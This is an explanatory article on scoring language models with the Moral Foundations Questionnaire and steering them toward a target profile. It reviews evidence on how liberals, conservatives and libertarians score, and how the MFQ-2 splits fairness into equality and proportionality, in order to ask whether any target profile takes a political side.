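# Steering language models toward a Moral Foundations Questionnaire profile: is the target a political choice?

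## The questionnaire, the profile and what it means to steer a model

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is a survey that psychologists designed to score how much weight a person gives to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers now also put its questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some researchers try to change the models' scores.

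A developer may want a model's moral outlook to be a deliberate choice instead of a by-product of training. She needs to state that outlook in a form her team can check, so she writes down five numbers, one for each concern (or six if she uses the MFQ-2, a 2023 revision that divides fairness in two). Her team then adjusts the model until its answers match the numbers. But liberals and conservatives in the United States score differently on the questionnaire, and her numbers may be closer to one group's scores than to the other's. The question is whether she could write any list that does not take a political side.

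### Moral foundations theory

The questionnaire rests on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct intuitive concerns, called "foundations". The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out the theory in *Intuitive ethics* (2004). They wanted to explain why moral codes differ enormously between societies yet keep returning to the same themes. They went through five works on human universals, cultural variation and the behaviour of other primates, and counted the social situations that those works described as provoking approval or disapproval. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity because so many religious codes regulate food, sex and the handling of the dead.

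Their explanation was that evolution has prepared human minds to react to such situations with flashes of feeling. Each reaction comes from a "module", a small piece of mental processing with its own set of triggers, which can grow over time. Compassion, for example, evolved around the distress of one's own child, but pictures of baby seals now set it off too. Cultures then build different virtues on these shared reactions, so the theory treats morality as both innate and learned.

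The list had grown to five foundations by 2009, when *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) made loyalty a separate foundation. Haidt and Joseph had placed loyalty among the virtues of hierarchy.

- **Care** is concern for suffering and for the vulnerable. A passer-by sees a man kick a dog and feels at once that it is wrong.
- **Fairness** covers reciprocity, justice and rights. A worker resents a colleague who skips the shared work and takes an equal share of the bonus.
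- **Loyalty** is the duty to stand by one's group. Supporters despise a player who passes the team's plans to a rival.
- **Authority** is respect for rank, tradition and legitimate leadership. A parent is shocked to hear a pupil insult a teacher.
- **Purity** grows out of disgust and concerns the body and the sacred. Haidt and Joseph mention American students who recoiled from a story about eating one's own dead pet, and then struggled to say whom it had harmed.

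Graham and colleagues called care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they focus morality on protecting individuals. They called loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because these tie people into groups, roles and duties.

The theory is descriptive. A high purity score means that purity weighs heavily in someone's judgements, not that it should. But when the developer in the example sets a score as a goal, she is saying how a model should answer.

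### The questionnaire and its scoring

The version in common use dates from July 2008. Graham, Nosek and colleagues formally published it in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). They wanted it to cover more than empathy and justice, the concerns that earlier instruments measured.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) has two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second, they rate 15 statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each part has three items for each foundation.

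Each part also contains one attention check, which does not count toward any score. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant someone's skill at mathematics is to moral judgement, and an attentive person rates it low. In the second, an attentive person agrees with the statement that doing good is better than doing bad.

The table scores an invented answer sheet. The sample items are paraphrases.

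| Foundation | One of its six items | Relevance answers | Agreement answers | Sum (0–30) | Mean (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Whether someone behaved cruelly | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 3 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Fairness | Whether someone withheld another person's rights | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Loyalty | Feeling pride in the history of one's country | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Authority | A soldier's duty to obey an order he disagrees with | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 18 | 3.0 |
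| Purity | The value of chastity | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 1.5 |

The five scores together are this person's profile. Some researchers report sums and others report means, and some number the scale from 1 to 6, so sums run from 6 to 36. Readers who compare studies need to convert the scores to the same scale. Subtracting 6 from a sum on the 6–36 scale gives the 0–30 equivalent.

The individualizing–binding gap condenses the profile further, into a single number. It is the mean of the individualizing scores minus the mean of the binding scores. For the invented respondent, the individualizing mean is (4.0 + 3.5) / 2 = 3.75, the binding mean is (2.5 + 3.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 2.33, and the gap is 1.42. In human samples the gap is wider among liberals than among conservatives. Participants in the study *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* averaged 4.60 on the individualizing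 foundations and 3.28 on the binding ones, a gap of 1.32. The study used the 1–6 numbering, but the extra point cancels in the subtraction.

The same cancellation also makes the gap useful when some respondents tend to agree with any statement. This tendency raises all five scores together, and an equal rise doesn't change the gap. But the cancellation also means that two quite different profiles can have the same gap.

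Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the structure of the MFQ on 11,496 people and found that five-factor models fitted the answers poorly. Care and fairness stayed intact, but the three binding foundations split into five. Loyalty, for instance, divided into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. Their better-fitting model still grouped the narrower factors under two broader ones, individualizing and binding, which favours the gap between those two over the separate binding scores as a summary.

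Norwegian data fit that grouping. In the answers of 1,282 Norwegians tabulated in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026), care and fairness correlate at 0.61 and the binding foundations correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations across the two groups are 0.08 to 0.37. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites cross-cultural analyses in which the foundations form one connected network in some societies instead of two clusters. It also examined the internal representations of 14 language models and found purity separate from loyalty and authority in 12 of them. The gap is therefore a reasonable measure for American and similar populations, and a rougher one for other populations and for models.

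Graham and colleagues wrote the relevance items for their 2009 study without any obvious link to partisan politics, leaving out topics such as gun rights and gay rights, so that people would not answer from their knowledge of what their own side believes. The agreement part of the 2008 questionnaire comes closer to party politics, because one of its fairness items is about rich children receiving an inheritance when poor children do not. Graham and colleagues also cautioned that relevance ratings reflect people's theories about their own moral judgement, which may differ from how they judge an actual case.

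### Giving the questionnaire to a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Researchers can get a rating from this process in two ways.

One way to score a model on the questionnaire is to let it answer and record the digit. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave each model one item at a time, told it to begin its reply with an integer from 0 to 5, and repeated every question ten times. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, ran the whole MFQ-2 100 times for each of four models in each of eight languages. Repetition is necessary because a model picks tokens partly at random, so a single answer may be a fluke. The method works with any model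 that replies in text, but it takes many queries, and some replies contain no usable digit.

The other way is to skip the reply and read the probabilities. The researcher looks at the point where the answer should begin, keeps only the six tokens that stand for the digits of the scale, and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The item's score is then the expected value:

expected score = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

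If a model gives probability 0.2 to "3", 0.7 to "4" and 0.1 to "5", the expected score is 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.9. Six such scores are added to get a foundation score, as with human answers.

Sampling and probability reading can give slightly different results for the same model. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and Costa and colleagues used a low one, 0.1. At that temperature, the model in the example would answer "4" almost every time, so the recorded score would be 4.0 and the data would not show the probability it gave to "3". Reading the probabilities preserves this information, but only if the company behind the model discloses them. Some companies disclose probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so researchers have to estimate them for any missing digits.

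The wording of the prompt also matters. One Norwegian model that Andersen and Dichas tested almost always favoured the digit "1" until they added the Norwegian word for "answer" at the end of the prompt. They also ran the items with the scale reversed, since a model whose answers depend on the labels should then change its digits.

A model that ignores the questions can be hard to spot, because giving nearly the same above-midpoint answer to every item produces sums close to the human averages. Andersen and Dichas therefore kept the two attention checks. They calculated each model's probability of passing both and set aside any model below 92.2%, the rate at which their human respondents passed. Even a model that passes differs from a person filling in a form, because both teams presented each item in a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier answers or try to be consistent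 with them.

### Three ways to steer

Steering a model means deliberately shifting its answers in a chosen direction. It starts from the model's default profile, which is measured with a prompt that names no persona or ideology.

A **persona prompt** is an instruction to answer as a described person. Costa and colleagues told each model that it was role-playing a persona, briefly described the persona, and then presented the MFQ item. Descriptions vary in how directly they indicate the answers. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona who puts loyalty, tradition and respect for institutions ahead of individual wishes, which nearly specifies the binding scores. Another was an adult Norwegian with moderate views who had been randomly selected for a survey. They left a third out of their comparison with real Norwegians because it gave the model the answer by stating which foundations Norwegians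 rank higher. A persona prompt doesn't change the model itself, and its influence ends when the text is removed.

**Activation steering** works on the model while it runs. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, the activations, represents the text so far. The researcher writes two contrasting sentences, one expressing loyalty and one expressing betrayal, for example, and runs both through the model. Subtracting the average activations for the betrayal sentence from those for the loyalty sentence, at one chosen layer, gives a steering vector **v**. While the model answers the questionnaire, the software adds a multiple of that vector to the activations **h** at the same layer:

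**h** ← **h** + α**v**

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes toward betrayal. Andersen and Dichas used a single pair of sentences for each vector. A more elaborate version averages over many pairs, so that accidental differences between two sentences matter less. The prompt stays the same throughout, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only when the developer publishes the model.

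**Fine-tuning** is further training that changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The developer can supply examples of the answers she wants and adjust the weights to make such answers more likely. She can also have people compare pairs of answers and train the model toward the ones they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or have the model criticize and revise its own answers against a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional method. The change lasts without any special prompt, so fine-tuning can move the model's default profile. Companies already fine-tune their chatbots to be helpful and safe, and that training may shift MFQ scores even if nobody measures them.

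### Target profiles and distance

A target profile is the set of scores toward which someone tries to move a model. These scores can come from a survey. The 2008 scoring sheet gives the averages of politically moderate Americans: 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. The Norwegian averages, converted to the same scale, are fairly close at 20.7, 21.0, 15.6, 16.0 and 14.0. A developer could also use the profile of one political group, or choose scores that no surveyed population has.

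She can measure how far a model is from its target by squaring the difference on each foundation, adding the squares and taking the square root. The invented respondent above differs from the moderate American average by 3.8, 0.5, −1.0, 1.5 and −3.6 points, which gives a distance of about 5.6.

That calculation treats every departure from the target alike, although some combinations of scores are common among people and others are rare. Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for this:

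d² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

Here **x** is the model's profile, **μ** is the human average, and Σ is a table of how much each human score varies and how much the scores vary together. Among the Norwegians, care and fairness scores have standard deviations of 4.2 and 3.8 and tend to rise and fall together. On these two scores alone, a model one standard deviation above average on both would have a d² of about 1.2. A model one above on care and one below on fairness would be the same simple distance from the average, but its d² would be about 5.1 because few Norwegians answer that way.

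Neither measure shows the direction in which a model differs from the average. If a model matches the moderate American average except that its care and fairness sums are each 3 points higher, its simple distance from the average is 4.2. The distance is also 4.2 if both sums are 3 points lower. But the per-item gap is half a point wider than the average in the first case, which is the liberal direction, and half a point narrower in the second. A developer who reports the distance therefore also needs to report the gap for readers to know which way the model leans.

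## How liberals and conservatives differ on the questionnaire

The argument that every list of scores takes a political side starts from the claim that liberals and conservatives give the five foundations different weights. Graham and colleagues proposed this in 2009 as the "moral foundations hypothesis". They expected liberals to base their morality mainly on care and fairness, and conservatives to draw on all five more evenly. On this view, a conservative can care a good deal about suffering and still differ from a liberal, because loyalty, authority and purity matter to her about as much.

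Their first test used 1,613 adults from Project Implicit, a research website that assigns its volunteers to studies at random. The volunteers placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative and rated the relevance of 15 moral concerns. More conservative volunteers gave lower ratings to care and fairness and higher ratings to the binding foundations. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and income. Politics predicted the ratings better than any of these factors.

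Graham and colleagues also looked for the pattern without rating scales. They asked 8,193 visitors to another research site, YourMorals.org, how much money they would want to do things such as kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. Conservatives asked for much more money than liberals did to violate loyalty, authority or purity, while liberals asked for slightly more to violate care. The researchers also counted foundation-related words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches and found the same pattern.

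### Average scores by political group

Graham and colleagues had surveyed about 35,000 self-identified liberals and conservatives by the time they presented the full questionnaire in 2011, according to USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California college where Graham taught. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) compares the average scores of 64,109 liberals, 13,537 conservatives and 8,539 libertarians, all visitors to YourMorals.org who had grown up in the United States.

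The table gives average scores per item for liberals and conservatives, on a scale from 0 to 5. The moderate column comes from the scoring sheet of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, with each sum divided by six, and may describe a different sample.

| Foundation | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.03 | 2.73 |
| Fairness | 3.76 | 3.42 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
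| Loyalty | 2.14 | 2.67 | 3.12 | 2.25 |
| Authority | 2.12 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 2.16 |
| Purity | 1.37 | 2.10 | 3.00 | 1.35 |
| Individualizing–binding gap | 1.84 | 0.89 | −0.12 | 0.99 |

Conservatives score nearly the same on every foundation, between 3.00 and 3.32. Liberals score much higher on care and fairness than on the binding foundations. Moderates score close to halfway between the two groups on every foundation.

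Most of the difference comes from the binding foundations. Liberals and conservatives are 0.65 points apart on care and 0.74 on fairness, but 1.63 apart on purity. On the 0–30 scale, the average liberal scores 8.2 on purity and the average conservative scores 18.0. The gap between the average care and fairness score and the average binding score is 1.96 points larger for liberals than for conservatives, and the binding scores account for nearly two thirds of that difference.

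Most of these volunteers found the site through publicity about psychological research or by searching for words related to morality. Of its American visitors, 61.5% called themselves liberal and 13.5% called themselves conservative. Conservatives who seek out a psychology website may not be typical, so the figures are better evidence for the direction of the differences than for their exact size in the American population.

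### How far the two groups overlap

A one-point difference in averages can separate two groups almost completely or hardly at all, depending on how much people vary within each group. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) gives the averages and standard deviations needed to work out the separation for 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives at Project Implicit. Each participant completed only some of the questionnaires, and the items predate those in the 2008 form.

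The usual measure is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation s within the groups:

d = (conservative mean − liberal mean) / s

If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the two distributions overlap by 2Φ(−|d|/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. The overlap is 100% when the groups are identical. The table applies both formulas to the published figures, with s² as the average of the two groups' variances. A negative d means that liberals score higher.

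| Foundation | Relevance: difference | d | Overlap | Agreement: difference | d | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.57 | −0.65 | 75% | −0.55 | −0.61 | 76% |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.77 | 70% | −0.70 | −0.89 | 66% |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.12 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 78% |
| Authority | 0.43 | 0.53 | 79% | 1.20 | 1.37 | 49% |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 72% | 1.41 | 1.34 | 50% |

If one liberal and one conservative are picked at random from this sample, the liberal will rate care as more relevant than the conservative does about 68% of the time. The conservative will agree more strongly with the purity statements about 83% of the time. The two are about equally likely to give the higher rating for the relevance of loyalty.

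The care and fairness differences are about the same size among the Project Implicit respondents as among the YourMorals visitors, but the binding differences are not. On loyalty, the YourMorals groups are 0.98 points apart, while the Project Implicit groups are 0.12 apart on the relevance items and 0.47 apart on the agreement items. The size of the binding differences therefore depends on who answers and which items they see.

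People also tend to imagine larger differences than exist. Graham and colleagues asked participants in the 2012 study to complete the questionnaire as a "typical liberal" or a "typical conservative" would. The imagined groups differed by 1.41 points on average, compared with 0.57 for the real groups. Even participants who placed themselves at the two ends of the political scale differed by only 0.98. Participants answering as a typical conservative averaged 2.46 on the relevance of care, while real conservatives averaged 3.43. A developer who guessed at a conservative profile instead of looking one up would probably set care and fairness too low.

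The differences run in the same direction across the wider literature. In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that gave people the questionnaire and asked them to place themselves politically. Care and fairness generally went with liberal views, and loyalty, authority and purity with conservative ones. The strength of the link depended on whether the political question concerned social or economic issues. Kivikangas and colleagues also cautioned that the samples came from too narrow a range of places.

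### Do the items ask about politics directly?

One complaint about the questionnaire is that some of its binding items state conservative views. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* reproduces an authority item which says that men and women have different roles to play in society. A woman who respects her teachers, her employer and the courts may still reject that statement because she is a feminist, and this lowers her authority score. The loyalty item about pride in one's country's history and the purity item about chastity are open to the same objection. If conservatives score higher on authority partly because the items describe conservative positions, the link between the score and their politics is partly circular.

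A related criticism is that the binding items omit some kinds of group morality. Some psychologists argue that liberals have their own kind, built around social justice and shared responsibility. For example, refusing to cross a picket line shows loyalty to a group, but none of the loyalty items quoted so far would capture it.

Graham and colleagues kept partisan topics out of the relevance items, so if partisan wording produced the whole difference between liberals and conservatives, the difference should disappear in the relevance half of the table. For the binding foundations it shrinks considerably, with an average d of 0.46 on the relevance items and 1.09 on the agreement items. For care and fairness the two averages are nearly the same, at 0.71 and 0.75.

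Liberals and conservatives differ more on the binding foundations in the agreement items than in the relevance items, possibly because the agreement items are more partisan. Graham and colleagues expected this pattern for a different reason, which is that concrete statements should provoke moral intuitions more strongly than abstract questions about relevance. The published figures can't separate these explanations. The two groups still differ on purity and authority in the relevance items, but the evidence for loyalty is weak. The loyalty difference on those items is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.07, so the true difference could be zero.

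The theory traces purity to disgust, but The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, has cited 2019 research that found conservatives no more readily disgusted than liberals. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, however, conservatives scored about half a standard deviation higher than liberals on a disgust scale and about one and a half standard deviations higher on purity. Disgust alone is unlikely to explain a purity difference that large, and religious teaching about sex and the body may well explain some of the rest.

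### People who do not fit a single left–right scale

Graham and colleagues did not expect the division between individualizing and binding foundations to match left and right everywhere. They pointed out in their 2009 paper that socialist and communist movements have often put the group's welfare above individual rights, and that the right includes libertarians, who prize individual liberty.

Libertarians are the clearest exception in the data. They score as low as liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, about as low as conservatives on fairness, and lower than either on care. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), libertarians at YourMorals.org rated themselves 6.10 on economic issues, slightly to the right of conservatives (5.93). On social issues they rated themselves 2.49, much closer to liberals (1.66) than to conservatives (5.16). People who score low on loyalty,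 authority and purity can therefore still support free markets and small government.

The individualizing–binding gap is similar for libertarians (0.99) and moderates (0.89), so a developer who looked only at the gap would mistake a libertarian profile for a centrist one. The difference is visible in the full profile, where libertarians score lower than moderates on every foundation.

Libertarians had complained to the researchers that the questionnaire left out their central value, so Iyer and colleagues wrote extra items about liberty and gave them to 3,732 people. Some items concerned economic liberty, such as the right of successful business people to enjoy their wealth, and others concerned the freedom to live as one chooses. Libertarians averaged 4.27 on economic liberty, conservatives 3.88 and liberals 2.32. Liberals and conservatives therefore differed by 1.56 points, nearly as much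 as they do on purity. But the MFQ has no score for economic liberty, so two people with the same five scores could disagree completely about taxes and regulation.

Religious belief makes the political differences harder to interpret because it overlaps with conservatism and is itself associated more strongly with loyalty, authority and purity than with care. Graham and colleagues worried that the amounts of money people demanded for violations in their 2009 study might reflect churchgoing rather than politics, so they added religious attendance to the statistical model. Politics still predicted all three binding foundations, with standardized coefficients of 0.42 for loyalty, 0.31 for authority and only 0.11 for purity. (A coefficient of 0.11 means that a person one standard deviation more conservative would score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher.) The coefficients for care and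 fairness were close to zero, at 0.06 and 0.07, with conservatives slightly less willing to take money for a violation.

This result concerns imagined payments, and the same adjustment might affect questionnaire scores differently. It is still a reason for caution about purity, the foundation on which liberals and conservatives in the YourMorals sample differ most. A devout left-wing voter may well score higher on purity than a conservative who never goes to church.

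The pattern is also weaker among Black Americans. Davis, Rice and colleagues (2016) reported that the moral foundations hypothesis "does not replicate well in Black samples". Religion may partly explain this. Black Americans are on average more religious than white Americans, but most support the Democratic Party, so strong binding concerns would not separate Democrats from Republicans among them as they do among white Americans.

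**Voters outside the United States** resemble Americans on average. In their first 2009 study, Graham and colleagues compared 695 Americans, 477 Britons and 417 people from other countries, and found no significant difference in how politics related to the ratings. *Fundamentos morales, identidad política y cultura fuera de Estados Unidos*, a meta-analysis of samples from outside the United States, combined 46 studies with 96,851 participants from 89 countries as well as Hong Kong and Taiwan. The correlations supported the theory's predictions and were similar in size to those Kivikangas and colleagues found in mainly American samples.

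Average scores are harder to compare across countries than correlations are, because comparing averages requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the underlying concern in the same way in each country. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of psychological tests, cites a study of 27 countries in which the questionnaire's five-factor model failed, and a comparison of Iranian and American samples that did not support measurement invariance. A purity score of 3.0 may not indicate the same level of concern in Iran as in the United States. A developer who wants to know whether a profile would look conservative to Iranians needs Iranian averages and some evidence that the items work in Iran.

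### Do moral scores shape politics, or politics the scores?

Moral foundations theory holds that the foundations are a source of political views. According to the theory, people are born with a "first draft" of all five, which experience then edits. This draft varies from person to person and is partly heritable. A child who readily feels respect for authority will find some stories and arguments more appealing than others and may grow into a conservative. Graham and colleagues cite earlier studies of related traits, including right-wing authoritarianism, as evidence of heritability. Iyer and colleagues extend the account to libertarians, suggesting that people who feel less empathy come to place less weight on care, which makes libertarian ideas more attractive to them.

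Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith argued the reverse in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), that people adjust their moral judgements to suit their politics. They used panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, so researchers can see which answers predict later changes in the others. Political beliefs predicted later moral scores. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* instead attributes both sets of concerns to deeper psychological motives. If so, neither politics nor the foundations need cause the other.

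In the stereotype study, participants of every political leaning knew which way a typical liberal or conservative would answer, so a committed partisan could unintentionally answer as she thinks her side should. But the real groups are less than half as far apart as the imagined ones, so not everyone is fully doing this. Graham and colleagues also measured political identity indirectly, by timing how quickly people associated liberal and conservative politicians with themselves. This measure produced the same pattern of moral scores, which makes it less likely that the pattern depends on how people interpret the labels "liberal" and "conservative", but it doesn't show whether people's politics or their moral views came first.

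The theory allows for some political influence, since experience revises the innate foundations and people who join a political movement absorb its stories. Evidence that politics changes adult scores is therefore compatible with innate foundations, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the scores explain why someone is liberal or conservative. The developer has the same problem whether the morality or the politics came first, because a profile can still resemble that of one political side.

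### From a profile to a person's politics

The difference between the liberal and conservative averages is a poor guide to an individual's politics. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and someone guesses each person's politics by whether a single score falls above or below the midpoint between the two averages. With the Project Implicit figures, the guesses would be right for about 75% of people using the agreement items on purity, about 63% using the relevance items on care, and about 52% using the relevance items on loyalty. Random guessing would be right for 50%.

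Using several scores together should improve guesses about a person's politics, but an analysis by Iyer and colleagues suggests that some uncertainty would remain. They sorted 3,094 people into three groups by how similar their answers were, using the five foundation scores and the two liberty scores but no information about politics. One group had a profile very close to the liberal average, and 73.6% of its members called themselves liberal, while 3.8% called themselves conservative.

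The second group had the flat profile of the average conservative, with all five foundation scores between 3.15 and 3.35. Only 44.1% of its members called themselves conservative, while 17.5% were liberals, 17.2% were moderates and 11.7% were libertarians. The conservative share would be higher in a balanced sample, because liberals were heavily overrepresented on the site. But nearly one in five of the conservatives in the analysis also belonged to the group with the liberal profile.

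## Fairness split into equality and proportionality

Liberals score higher than conservatives on the old fairness scale, but this doesn't mean that conservatives are indifferent to fairness. Many people on the left think it unfair that some people have far more than others, while many on the right think it unfair when someone who works hard ends up with no more than someone who doesn't. Both groups would say that fairness matters to them, so a single score for how much it matters can hide their disagreement about what is fair.

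The MFQ-2 gives each of these ideas its own score. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, introduced it as a replacement for the older form. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a description of the populations that psychologists study most.)

### Why the psychologists revised the questionnaire

Critics had argued for a decade that moral foundations theory neglected concern about inequality. Others wanted it to include rewards for merit. In *All Things Being Equal*, Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019) tested two candidate foundations, proportionality and equity, on two samples of 1,499 American adults. Both foundations proved distinct from the original five, and equity consistently predicted people's political leaning. Atari and colleagues avoid the word "equity" because older research used it for rewards in proportion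 to contribution, while many people now use it for equal outcomes.

The old fairness items also produced inconsistent answers. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers to a scale's items are, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. In three of the samples that Atari and colleagues collected for the revision, the old fairness scale reached only 0.62 to 0.67.

The MFQ-2 has new items for every foundation and omits the original questionnaire's relevance ratings, which had lowered consistency and confused some researchers. Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Each foundation's score is the average rating of its six statements.

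### What the two scales measure

The table gives the definitions from the revision and paraphrases some of the items.

| | Equality | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes for individuals | Intuitions about individuals getting rewarded in proportion to their merit or contribution |
| An item about society | The world would be better if everyone earned the same | Hard workers should have a higher standard of living |
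| An item about work | People who pursue a goal together should share the reward equally, even if some worked harder | The size of a pay rise should reflect the worker's effort |
| An item about feelings | Being upset that some people in the country have much more money than others | Being pleased when cheaters are caught and punished |

Suppose three colleagues receive a joint bonus of $9,000 for a project on which one worked 60 hours, one 30 and one 10. Under equality, the fair split is $3,000 each. Under proportionality, if hours are the measure of contribution, the fair split is $5,400, $2,700 and $900.

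The two scales are separate, so a person can score high on both. She might divide half the bonus equally and half by hours, which gives the colleagues $4,200, $2,850 and $1,950. Someone who scores low on both might prefer to give the most to the colleague with the greatest need, a preference that neither scale measures.

The definition of equality includes equal treatment, but all six equality items concern how much people end up with. None covers equality before the law or equal opportunity. The original pool of statements, listed in the supplement to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, included one that everyone should have equal opportunities in life. Americans rated it 4.30 on average, compared with 2.43 for the statement that the world would be better if everyone earned the same. Only the second is in the final questionnaire. Someone can therefore score low on equality and still strongly support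 equal rights.

The pool also included two statements about dividing a bonus. Americans averaged 3.73 on giving the most to those who contributed the most and 2.11 on giving everyone the same amount. The Indian averages were closer together, at 3.96 and 3.02.

### How the researchers built and tested the scales

Atari and colleagues started with 116 statements and tested them in five rounds on 8,672 people from 25 populations.

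| Study | Participants | Populations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 840 | United States, India | Cut 116 statements to 90 |
| 1b | 971 | United States, India, Iran | Cut 90 to 71 |
| 1c | 1,549 | United States, Ecuador, China | Cut 71 to 49 and add one |
| 2 | 3,902 | 19 further nations | Choose the final 36 and compare nations |
| 3 | 1,410 | United States, India, Canada | Compare the scores with the old MFQ and other scales |

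Study 2 recruited about 200 people in each nation, from Argentina to the United Arab Emirates, and matched the samples to national demographics. The participants still had to be educated enough to complete an online survey.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people answer in similar ways. A model with six factors fitted the combined answers well, with a comparative fit index of 0.979 out of 1. A stricter version, which tied each item to a single factor and applied the same structure to every nation, scored 0.896, just below the common minimum of 0.90.

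Some items follow their factor more closely than others, as measured by their loadings. The three equality items about everyone having the same income or money load at 0.81 to 0.88, while the item about sharing a reward equally, which is closest to the bonus case, loads at only 0.38. The equality score therefore mainly measures support for equal incomes. Two proportionality items have even lower loadings. The one about punishing cheaters loads at 0.29, and the one about recognizing people's merits loads at 0.27, compared with 0.40 on authority.

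The equality and proportionality scales are both more internally consistent than the old fairness scale. In Study 3, alpha was 0.87 for equality and 0.78 for proportionality, compared with 0.67 for the old scale. Study 2 used omega, a related measure that allows for differences between items. Omega averaged 0.89 for equality and 0.83 for proportionality, and was at least 0.77 for both scales in every nation.

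Equality and proportionality scores are also reasonably comparable across countries. The researchers estimated the share of item parameters that differed between countries and accepted up to 25%. The share was 21.9% for equality and 11.4% for proportionality, but 39.5% for purity, so they advised caution in comparing countries' average purity scores.

### Politics and religion

People in Study 2 placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right, and Atari and colleagues predicted these positions from all six foundation scores at once. Each coefficient is the change in a person's expected position when one score rises by a point and the other five stay the same. The table also gives coefficients for religiosity from Study 2 and simple correlations from Study 3, whose participants were mostly American.

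| Related measure | Statistic | Equality | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the left–right scale (higher is further right) | Coefficient | −0.57 | 0.30 |
| Religiosity | Coefficient | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Religiosity | Correlation | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for redistribution | Correlation | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| Preference for rewarding merit | Correlation | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Each additional point on equality predicts a political position 0.57 points further left, and each additional point on proportionality predicts one 0.30 points further right. Equality had the largest coefficient of the six foundations, followed by authority at 0.55. People at both political extremes scored higher on equality and lower on proportionality than a straight line would predict.

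Proportionality is a weaker sign of political side than equality. Its correlation with support for redistribution is −0.10 in this sample, which could be chance. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes it as a bridge between liberal and conservative morality because both sides value it. Equality also correlates at 0.42 with a preference for rewarding merit, which is odd if people who score high on it want everyone to earn the same. This may be because some respondents agree with most statements. Subtracting the equality score from the proportionality score would remove much of that effect, as the individualizing–binding gap does for the older questionnaire.

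Proportionality has a weak positive correlation with religiosity that could be due to chance, but its coefficient is clearly negative when the other five foundations are held constant. This is probably because people who value merit also tend to score higher on the binding foundations, which are associated with religious belief. In Study 2, Muslims averaged higher than Christians on both equality (3.37 vs. 2.95) and proportionality (4.15 vs. 3.92), and people without a religion averaged lowest on both (2.81 and 3.74). A high equality score therefore does not indicate a secular outlook, even though it is associated with left-wing politics.

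### How the two scores relate in different societies

The correlation between equality and proportionality averaged 0.21 across the 19 nations, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In Study 3, whose participants were mostly American, it was 0.02. Support for equal shares is therefore almost unrelated to support for rewarding effort among Belgians and Americans, but Emiratis who value one tend to value the other.

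Atari and colleagues suggest that equality and proportionality are more separate in societies culturally closer to the United States. The correlation they estimate is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

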